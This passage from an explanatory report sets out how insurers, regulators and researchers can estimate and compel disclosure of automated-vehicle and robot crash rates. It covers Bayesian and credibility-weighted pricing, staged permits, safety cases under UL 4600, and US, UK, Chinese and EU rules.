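The simplest estimate divides crashes by miles, which gives between 1.5 and 6 crashes per million miles. Three crashes could easily be due to luck, so the assessor also uses what is known about similar companies. The resulting *Bayesian* estimate starts from a belief formed before seeing the company's record (the *prior*) and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

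1. **Start with the class average.** Similar companies average 4 crashes per million miles. The assessor describes the spread around that average with a gamma distribution, a curve often used for rates because it excludes negative values. Its shape is 2 and its rate is 0.5 per million miles. In effect, the assessor treats the general knowledge as if it were a record of 2 crashes in 0.5 million miles, which is 4 per million.
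2. **Add the company's own record.** Its 3 crashes go on top of the 2, and its miles go on top of the 0.5 million.
3. **Divide.** The estimate is (2 + crashes) ÷ (0.5 + millions of miles).

| Company's mileage | Calculation | Estimated crashes per million miles | 95% range | Chance that the true rate is below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 5 ÷ 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 to 10.2 | 37% |
| 2 million | 5 ÷ 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 4.1 | 97% |

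The same three crashes make the company look worse than average in one row and much better in the other. If a cautious insurer assumes the lower mileage, the company can prove that it drove 2 million miles and cut its estimated crash rate by 60%.

An insurer that initially considers the two mileages equally likely gets an estimate of 3.8, which is above the midpoint because three crashes are slightly more likely at the lower mileage. That is almost exactly the class average, so the insurer learns almost nothing from the crash count without the mileage. A company that had driven 2 million miles would want to disclose its mileage, but one that had driven only 0.5 million would prefer not to, since disclosure would raise its estimate to 5.0. If the insurer asks privately and still gets no answer, it therefore has some reason to move its estimate towards 5.0.

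The class average is the weakest part of the calculation. If it were 8 instead of 4, with the same shape, the estimates would be 6.7 and 2.2. The class average matters much less at the higher mileage because the company's own record outweighs it.

Real companies' crash rates also differ widely. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared reported crashes in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 per million driverless miles during its pilot, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later commercial service. An average of the two would have been a poor estimate for either company. The available averages also come mostly from companies that publish mileage, which may be safer than those that don't, so it makes sense to use a wide prior and show the result for several averages.

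### Counting each event once

One crash can produce a federal report, a dozen news stories and a lawsuit. If the assessor counts one of the company's three crashes three times, the total becomes five, and the estimate at 2 million miles rises from 2.0 to 2.8.

It is often hard to spot when several reports repeat the same source. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* cites TechCrunch for the two Austin crashes involving remote operators. TechCrunch and Electrek both used the same federal file, so all three accounts go back to narratives that Tesla wrote. Similarly, Fortune attributes its figure of one Tesla robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles to Electrek.

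The remedy is a list that gives each event one row, identified by date, place and vehicle, and puts every document about the event in that row. The assessor then notes what each document adds. A lawsuit might add data from the car's computer, and a police report might add an independent witness. A news story that only summarises the federal report does not increase the count or make it more reliable.

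### From a crash rate to a premium

Insurers have combined a customer's own record with a group average for decades, in a method called *credibility theory*. The *credibility weight* is the share of the estimate that comes from the customer's own record. In the example, it is the company's mileage divided by its mileage plus 0.5 million. At 0.5 million miles the weight is 50%, and at 2 million it is 80%:

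0.8 × 1.5 (own rate) + 0.2 × 4 (class average) = 2.0.

Real weights may be much lower. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculated them for Waymo in four cities, using 648 crashes and an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026.

| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
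|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

At these weights, a city would need about 56 million miles before its own record counted for half. If a city's crash rate varied over time only by chance, less than one million miles would be enough, by a rough calculation from the same totals.

 

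Jang's method also accounts for variation between software versions and quarters, which was much larger than chance would produce. Some of the extra variation may be an artefact, because no public source gives Waymo's mileage by version. Even so, the simple model in the invented example probably gives too much weight to a short record.

Software updates are one reason, because they make older miles weaker evidence. If the invented company has just installed a major update, the insurer might give its old record half weight. The 3 crashes in 2 million miles would then count as 1.5 in 1 million, and the estimate would rise from 2.0 to 2.3.

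Jang also tried to predict crash rates in Miami, Boston and Denver by measuring how closely their streets resembled those of the four cities in the table. Boston resembled San Francisco, for instance. With so few cities, this did no better than treating all the cities as equally similar, and Jang estimates that about twelve would be needed to show a benefit. The predictions also look too low, ranging from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, while the lowest rate in any of the four cities was 2.9.

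To set a price, the insurer also needs to know how many crashes lead to claims and what the claims cost. Waymo's reported crashes outnumber its liability claims by more than ten to one, because many are minor or someone else's fault. If one crash in ten leads to a claim and the average claim costs $50,000, the insurer should expect to pay $25,000 per million miles at a rate of 5.0 crashes per million miles, or $10,000 at a rate of 2.0.

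The insurer then adds a *loading*, an extra charge in case the estimate is wrong. If it adds one standard deviation of the estimated crash rate, the two figures become about $36,000 and $14,500, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The company would save more than $21,000 per million miles by proving the higher mileage.

The premium for a fleet that shares software needs a further loading. A faulty update can reach thousands of robots at once, as Actuarial Post points out, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't affect the insurer's other customers. An insurer can limit this risk by capping its total payout for losses from the same update.

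### Contract terms that produce evidence

Some contract terms make up for missing information. One is a large *deductible*, the part of each loss that the company pays itself. Grossman shows that a seller's willingness to offer a full warranty can reassure buyers who can't check quality. A company's willingness to accept a large deductible can reassure an insurer in a similar way, because the deductible costs the company little if its cars rarely crash. But a company close to bankruptcy might also accept one, knowing it could never pay, so the insurer should ask for a deposit or a bank guarantee.

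An insurer can exclude risks it can't estimate, such as freeway driving or remote driving. Exclusions suit a company whose evidence covers only part of its operations. They can also leave an injured person without compensation, so a regulator that requires insurance should check what the policy excludes.

An *audit right* lets the insurer inspect mileage logs and incident records during the policy. It is most useful when it lists the records in advance, including those that former employees and court cases have shown to exist, such as counts of drivers who ignore repeated warnings. The premium can adjust automatically once the insurer has verified the mileage.

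If a company gives a false answer on its insurance application, and that answer affected the insurer's decision, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy retroactively and refuse to pay. The rules vary by state, and some protect injured third parties from the consequences. Insurers therefore need to ask questions exact enough that a false answer can be identified, such as "How many miles did your cars drive without a human on board between January and June?" "Is your system safe?" is too vague for that.

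### What Waymo's insurance claims showed

The best-known evidence from insurance concerns Waymo. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led a first study of 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported that nobody had filed a bodily injury claim and that property damage claims were significantly less frequent than for human drivers.

The follow-up covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo (2024) reported 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, using a baseline of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to Jang's summary. This second comparison avoids Tesla's practice of comparing new cars with an old national fleet.

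The percentages are based on nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance. Because two is such a small count, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, but even the low end is a large advantage.

Swiss Re and Waymo co-wrote the study. Neither is neutral, since Waymo gains from a good result and Swiss Re may hope to sell insurance to the industry. Injury claims can also arrive years after a crash. But people outside Waymo decide whether to file a claim, so claims are harder for the company to influence than a crash narrative. The independent IIHS study used different data and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

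This shows that an insurer with a developer's claims and mileage could build the same kind of record for that developer, even if the developer publishes no safety data. But it isn't evidence about any other company.

### How insurers price Tesla's software and humanoid robots

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners about 50% less per mile while FSD is on. It started in Arizona and planned to add Oregon a month later, according to Coverager's *Lemonade launches Autonomous Car Insurance*. Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) reports that a collaboration with Tesla gives Lemonade access to vehicle data that separates FSD miles from manual ones. Tesla therefore gives an insurer some data that it doesn't give the public.

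The total bill falls by less than half. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) explains that customers on this kind of policy pay a fixed base rate plus a charge per mile. If the base were $40 a month and the charge 6 cents a mile, a customer who drove 1,000 miles, 600 of them with FSD, would pay $82 instead of $100.

Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) quotes Lemonade's reason for the discount, "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk". Lemonade loses money if it is wrong about the risk, so the discount is better evidence than an advertisement. It is still weak evidence that FSD halves crashes, because Lemonade may have set the price partly to attract customers, people use FSD more on highways, and a human supervises throughout. Lemonade's insurance claims over the next few years will be more informative, if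 it publishes them.

Chinese insurers were the first to insure humanoid robots. Ping An, CPIC and PICC have all introduced robot policies since September 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*. PICC's policy covers damage to the robot, including from falls and cyberattacks, and injuries and property damage the robot causes to others, according to the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025).

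CPIC's branch in Ningbo sells cover by the day, week or month. Zhang (2025) describes this as a response to the growth of robot rentals. Short terms also suit an insurer with little data, because it can change its price after a few weeks instead of a year. CPIC says it assesses risk by simulating human patterns of behaviour. None of the three insurers appears to have published its claims rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the method works.

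A robotics manager told Zhang that one robot had broken its leg while dancing and another had bumped into someone while walking. If most early claims are for damage to the robots themselves, the overall claims rate could be low despite a worrying number of injuries, or high because of robot damage alone. An assessor should ask for injury claims and robot damage claims separately.

Other insurers, namely Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general business liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*. A warehouse that buys a robot can't therefore assume that its existing policy covers an injury the robot causes. An exclusion is weak evidence that a particular robot is dangerous, because insurers also avoid risks they have no data on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat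 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* focuses its proposals on the lack of loss data.

### A permit in stages

A regulator with the same file can issue a limited permit, then expand or withdraw it based on the results, so it doesn't have to choose between banning the cars and allowing them everywhere.

Suppose the regulator allows a large fleet only when there is at least a 95% chance that the crash rate is below 4 per million miles. The invented company passes if it has driven 2 million miles, which gives a 97% chance, but fails if it has driven 0.5 million, which gives 37%. If the company won't document its mileage, the regulator can assume the lower figure. The company still decides whether to disclose, at least where the regulator has no power to compel it.

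A company that fails could still get a permit for 50 cars. At 40,000 miles a year each, they would drive 2 million miles in a year. If the true rate is as bad as 10 crashes per million miles, they would have about 20 crashes, compared with 200 for a fleet of 500. The cap limits the harm from a mistake, but it also slows learning, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, delay allows crashes they would have prevented.

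The permit should state in advance what will suspend it. If 50 cars together drive 0.5 million miles a quarter, the regulator might suspend driverless operation after four crashes in one quarter. A fleet with a true rate of 2 crashes per million miles would reach that threshold by bad luck in about 2% of quarters. A fleet with a true rate of 10 would have a 73% chance of being caught in the first quarter. Lowering the threshold to three crashes would raise the chance of catching the dangerous fleet to 88%, but it would also suspend the safe one in about 8% of quarters.

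A regulator should suspend a permit without needing statistics if a company leaves part of a crash out of a report, as Cruise did, or misses a mileage report. Other events call for a narrower restriction. After incidents in construction zones, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways but let them keep operating on other streets. Miles should count towards the next stage only if the company drove them in similar conditions. Otherwise, it could qualify for downtown by driving in empty suburbs.

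### Writing a finding that can survive new evidence

A researcher has no premium or permit to adjust later, so the uncertainty has to be in the finding itself. For the invented company, it could read:

> *In the first half of 2026, the company's driverless cars had three police-reportable crashes on surface streets in the city. We put their mileage at between 0.5 million and 2 million, which gives an estimate of 2 to 5 crashes per million miles. Allowing for chance, the rate could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 10. Similar companies average about 4. This evidence does not show whether the company is better or worse than average. Verified mileage of 2 million or more would make a better-than-average record likely.*

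The last sentence specifies what the company should release if it disagrees. Before publication, the researcher should send the company the draft and a specific request for mileage. If the company doesn't reply, the researcher can mention that in the finding, without presenting it as proof of danger.

A headline can leave out the range, so the claim should be accurate without it. "Three crashes, and a company that won't disclose its mileage" meets that standard, but "Robotaxis crash more than rivals" does not, even though 5.0 is above the average of 4.

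IIHS was similarly careful about its Waymo study. According to Carrier Management, the institute's president said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data weren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. The researchers gave crash counts for the other companies but no rates.

IIHS also estimates that about half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, are never reported to the police. Companies have stronger reasons than private drivers to report their crashes, so comparisons with police data tend to make automated cars look worse than they are. A researcher whose finding is unfavourable to a company should disclose this bias, because it is the first objection the company's engineers will raise.

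## Compelling disclosure: safety cases, mileage reports and confidential audits

An insurer can refuse to quote a price and California can refuse a permit if a company withholds its data, but most assessors have no such leverage. Legislators and regulators can make disclosure compulsory. A short list of requirements is easier to pass and enforce than a long one, so it helps to know which disclosures would be most useful.

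### The shortest useful list

Five kinds of data would close most of the gaps in the public record on automated cars.

| Data | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Miles driven each month in each city, with driverless and supervised miles separate | Calculate a crash rate and compare it with human drivers on the same streets |
| Number of vehicles in use | Check whether the mileage is plausible |
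| Software version, for miles as well as crashes | Judge how far an old record applies to the current release |
| Injury severity, in the codes that police use | Compare crashes of the same severity |
| A few defined events without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus | Find faults that crash counts miss |

Most of these items appear in one of two proposals from 2026. In their IIHS study of Waymo, Teoh and colleagues ask for standardised mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised operation listed separately. They also want NHTSA to record injuries on the KABCO scale that police databases use. The scale runs from K (killed) through A, B and C (serious, minor and possible injury) to O (no injury). The federal crash file has its own categories, which look similar but don't correspond directly to those on the KABCO scale.

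The other changes on the IIHS list would make the crash file easier to use. NHTSA would mark one primary record for each crash, stop companies from redacting entire narratives, and use standard codes for damage, because terms like "minor damage" are vague. A new field would show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. The researchers want anyone to be able to download the file and get results immediately, as they can with NHTSA's databases of crashes by human drivers.

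The two senators' June letter, released by Senator Markey's office, asks for mileage, fleet size, crash severity and road type. It also covers events without a crash, such as traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. Companies would have to disclose the data and method behind any safety claim they publish. This requirement would expose choices like Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, but it would not affect a company that makes no safety claims.

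Neither proposal covers mileage by software version. Even if NHTSA published the version for every crash in its file, a drop from ten crashes under one version to five under the next would mean little without the miles driven under each.

Events without a crash are the hardest item to define. A "sudden or unplanned" stop could include a car waiting behind a double-parked van. A company that searches its recordings carefully will report more events than one that doesn't. The list should include only events with a clear test, such as running a red light or stopping in a live traffic lane for more than a set number of minutes. Each company should also explain how it detects them.

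Both proposals concern road vehicles. For robots, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of operation near people, and the events worth reporting would include falls, emergency stops and unplanned contact with a person.

### Objections about burden and purpose

When NHTSA refused in May to add mileage to its crash order, it cited the extra paperwork and said the order was meant to give early warning of defects. The extra paperwork would be modest. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. If a monthly mileage report took as long, the 106 listed companies would together spend about 2,500 hours a year on mileage reports, adding 13% to the time crash reports take now. Carmakers whose Level 2 systems are in private cars might need longer, because some of those cars send little data back. The IIHS proposal avoids this problem by covering only Level 4.

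The argument about purpose is even weaker. In the Waymo school-bus case, NHTSA itself used mileage to judge that the one incident it knew of was probably not the only one. The senators accept that the order may only be able to provide early warning at present, but they see that limit as the problem.

Companies have a better case against a rule when it asks for information that changes constantly. California proposed requiring developers of heavy automated trucks to list every route and local road they would use, but its DMV dropped the idea after companies said the list would be burdensome to maintain as they grew. Companies wouldn't have to revise a monthly mileage total whenever a truck took a different road.

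### How a safety case works

Mileage reports cover past driving, so they provide little evidence about a new system or a rare hazard. For those, a regulator can demand a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each.

Suppose a robotaxi developer is dealing with the hazard that its car hits someone and then moves while the person is underneath, as a Cruise car did in 2023. An invented fragment of its safety case might read:

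- **Claim:** After hitting a person, the car stays still until someone at the scene confirms that nobody is under it.
- **Argument:** The claim holds if the car recognises the contact, if it then keeps its brakes on, and if remote staff can't release the brakes without that confirmation.
- **Evidence:** The car recognised all 59 impacts in track tests with dummies. Engineers cut power and communications in 20 trials, and the brakes held each time. In 40 drills, remote staff never released the brakes early.

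A reviewer can find a problem with the fragment by arithmetic alone. Passing 59 out of 59 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%, so the tests don't support the claim that the car always stays still. The developer should either weaken the claim or run more tests.

If the dummy stood upright in front of the car in all 59 tests, the fragment would still look complete, with evidence for every step. But it would be wrong about a crash like Cruise's, in which the software misclassified the impact. To notice the gap, a reviewer would have to think of a kind of collision that the developer had not considered.

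Safety cases have failed like this in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official review in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the independent adviser had signed off reports without reading them.

### What a reviewer checks under UL 4600

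UL 4600 is the best-known American standard for automated vehicle safety cases. It requires certain documents, such as a hazard log, but lets developers choose their methods. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*, the safety case must combine analysis, simulation, track tests and safe testing on public roads, for the first vehicle and for every software update.

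An assessment under the standard concentrates on whether the case is "reasonably complete and well formed", in the words of its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. The reviewer can check that:

- the hazard log contains the hazards the standard tells developers to consider
- every claim leads to evidence
- the evidence comes from the software version now on the road
- the developer has given a reason for anything it left out.

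The reviewer must be independent of the developers but can work for the same company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, describes the job as mainly auditing whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team's experts assess the technical substance. A company can therefore truthfully say that an independent assessor reviewed its safety case under UL 4600 even if nobody outside the company has questioned its engineering.

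UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". An assessor who hears that a company conforms to the standard should ask who employed the reviewer, what the reviewer read and what they rejected. It also helps to ask which future event would prove each main claim false. A single movement with a person under the car would disprove the claim in the invented fragment, so the company should have to report any such movement.

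### Who reads the safety case in California

To get a permit under the rules California adopted in April, a developer must submit a safety case that covers at least 14 safety areas (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). At the federal level, NHTSA has encouraged developers for nearly a decade to publish voluntary self-assessments. These have tended to be general descriptions, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

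The California DMV requires developers to submit a comprehensive description of the safety case that explains how the evidence supports it. The department decided not to require all of the evidence because it can be "highly technical and voluminous". A developer could therefore describe its dummy tests accurately in a paragraph, and the DMV might never learn that all the dummies were standing up.

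The department can ask for more information and bring in outside experts under a contract that would require secrecy. A late draft of the deployment rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the main subjects to cover, including what happens when a part fails or when every part works but the car still misjudges a situation, and risks particular to machine learning. A developer that leaves out a required element has to justify the omission.

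This reading matters because the minimum test mileage shows very little about safety. If a car developer drove the required 100,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would exclude only injury-crash rates above 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Heavy trucks need a million miles, which would exclude rates above 3 per million if there were no injury crashes. The DMV must also be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but Covington notes that the rules don't define the term.

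Researchers and insurers have no right to read the safety case, though a researcher could request a redacted copy under the state's Public Records Act. The DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, which gives outsiders a chance to send it crash reports, test results or footage that the developer may have left out.

### Laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | What the public would see |
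|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules | In force | Level 3 and above, in California | Redacted records, on request |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Stuck in a House committee | Level 3 and above | Serious crashes and national mileage, minus confidential material |
| BUILD America 250 Act | A committee approved it, but the full House has not voted | Level 3 and above in trucks and other commercial vehicles | Crash reports much like today's |
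| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, with much of it awaiting detailed regulations | Vehicles the government authorises as self-driving | Government reports on safety |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 | Nearly all products, including robots and software | Whatever emerges in court |

#### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in February. It would require developers to have a safety case for every version of an automated driving system and to give it to NHTSA on request. Nobody would have to approve the safety case before the vehicle went on sale. Federal safety standards must be objective, and the law firm Sidley doubts that words in the bill such as "sufficient" and "appropriately" meet that requirement. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New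 Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* predicts disputes if NHTSA rejects a safety case that the company considers adequate.

Developers would also report total automated miles every quarter, including miles in paid service. This would be the first national mileage requirement, but the bill doesn't require developers to report miles by city or to report driverless miles separately. Human drivers in Phoenix have almost twice as many police-reported crashes per mile as those in San Francisco, so the same national crash rate could be better or worse than the human rate, depending on where the company drove. The mileage requirement would also end five years after NHTSA issued the rule, so a developer that started later might never report its miles.

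The bill would replace the Standing General Order for automated driving systems. Companies would no longer have to report crashes that only damaged property, unless a vehicle needed towing, and they would have at least 30 days instead of five to report a serious crash. The order would presumably continue for Level 2 systems.

Under the bill, states could no longer make companies report the serious crashes that the federal rule covers, unless the state's requirement was identical to the federal one. Read literally, this would let California demand extra details about minor crashes but not fatal ones. The restriction mentions only crash reports, so California could probably keep collecting data on mileage, immobilisations and hard braking. State agencies would get access to the federal data if they kept confidential material secret.

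A state also couldn't ban the sale of a vehicle whose developer had written a safety case that met the bill's requirements, even if no official had read it. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke a licence to operate.

#### The trucking provisions

The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to fund roads and public transport for five years, has a section on automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. It would not cover most robotaxis, because they are too small. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026), the manufacturer's safety case would have to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. That is a more precise test than "unreasonable risk", but it is hard to meet with driving data alone, because deaths are rare per mile. A new developer would have to rely on tests, simulation and analysis, and the manufacturer would certify the result itself.

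The bill would write the current crash-reporting duties into law for these vehicles. It would also commission a study of whether NHTSA's reporting requirements are adequate for public safety, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. That title overstates what happened, because a House committee, not the full House, approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May.

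Supporters hoped to pass both sets of rules before the existing transport law expired on 30 September. Congress instead extended that law to 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) reports that by early November the House had not debated the BUILD Act and had fewer than 20 working days left. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

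The trucking provisions could come back. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the House transport committee, wants to start next year's negotiations from the BUILD Act. The SELF DRIVE Act has worse prospects because it belongs to a different committee, where the two parties had not reached agreement by June. NHTSA could ask for mileage without waiting for either bill, in the permanent crash-reporting regulation it is already planning.

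#### Britain and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle to name an individual who answers for the safety information it gives the government. Giving false information, or withholding information the law requires, is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These *duties of candour* are aimed at conduct like Cruise's when it left the dragging out of its reports.

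The Act also provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to learn their causes, not to assign blame. They can obtain evidence without the company's consent and without waiting for a victim to sue. The government has been aiming to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027, so the duties have not yet been seriously tested.

China has paid more attention to Level 2 systems, which both American bills leave out. In 2025 its regulators tightened control of advertising and software updates for assisted driving. That September the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, with a planned start in 2027. The draft combined track tests, road tests and checks of the manufacturer's documents, and required cars to record data about the system's use. This would give officials much better evidence about a product like FSD, but the draft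 covered what the government and its test laboratories see, not what carmakers publish.

### What European courts will be able to demand

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds once an injured claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, and the claimant may still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

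A judge applying the directive to a case like *Benavides* could presume a defect once it was clear that the company had failed to produce crash data it held. The victim's family would not have to prove that anyone hid the data on purpose.

The directive doesn't help an assessor who only wants to know whether a fleet is safe, since somebody has to be hurt first. Judges must also consider trade secrets and can keep evidence confidential. An insurer is better placed than a researcher because, after compensating a victim, it can take over the claim and ask for the evidence itself.

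The new rules apply only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so most cars already on European roads stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until the same date to write the rules into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. An assessor should check the national law before relying on the presumption.

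### How much secrecy is reasonable

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A full safety case describes sensors, backup systems and known weaknesses, which would interest competitors and anyone planning an attack. Publication could also make engineers less candid. An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the hazard log has a reason to leave out half-formed worries, which are among the most useful entries in it.

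Even mileage has some commercial value. Competitors can combine it with fleet size to work out how heavily a company uses its cars, and monthly figures by city show where the company is expanding. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, but a market leader may have less to lose from doing so. Publishing the figures three months late would make them much less useful to competitors while keeping most of their value for researchers.

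Regulators can choose among several forms of access.

| Form of access | What it protects | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Only what the company may redact | The data and every calculation based on them |
| Release to vetted researchers | Trade secrets and personal details, if the researchers keep them safe | The published results, which other approved researchers can try to reproduce |
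| Confidential audit with a public summary | Almost everything | Who did the audit, what they examined and what they concluded |
| Aggregated data | Individual crashes, places and software versions | Overall rates and trends |

Aggregated data can hide the most important fault. Suppose a company's vehicles drive 2 million miles in the suburbs with two crashes and 200,000 miles downtown with four. The overall rate is 2.7 crashes per million miles, which looks acceptable, but the downtown rate is 20. Monthly figures for each city would help, but they would still hide the difference if both areas were in the same city.

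Vetted researchers could work with the detailed records and publish only their results. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data. A regulator or a university body should approve the researchers, because a company could turn down its critics. The researchers also need the right to publish their findings without the company's consent.

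A confidential audit suits material that should never become public, such as raw video and the evidence behind a safety case. An auditor can also check whether a company reports all its crashes. Suppose a fleet's sensors recorded 10,000 hard impacts that the company did not report, and an auditor examines 300 of them at random. If none of the 300 should have been reported, then probably fewer than 1% of the 10,000 should have been. That could still mean nearly 100 missed crashes, so an auditor who wants more assurance needs a larger sample.

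The public has to trust the auditor's conclusion, as it does with the Dutch vehicle authority's finding on FSD. To make the conclusion easier to trust, the summary should also state who paid for the audit, which software version and period it covered, how the auditor chose the sample, and what the company refused to show.

Four of the five items on the short list can be made public after a short delay, with details that identify victims removed: mileage, fleet size, injury severity and the defined events. For the fifth, software versions, NHTSA could publish a code letter instead of the real version number, so that outsiders could match miles to crashes without learning what the company had changed. A rival might still work out from the dates which release a letter stood for. If a company can show that this would cause real harm, the version data could go only to vetted researchers, while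 the mileage totals stayed public.
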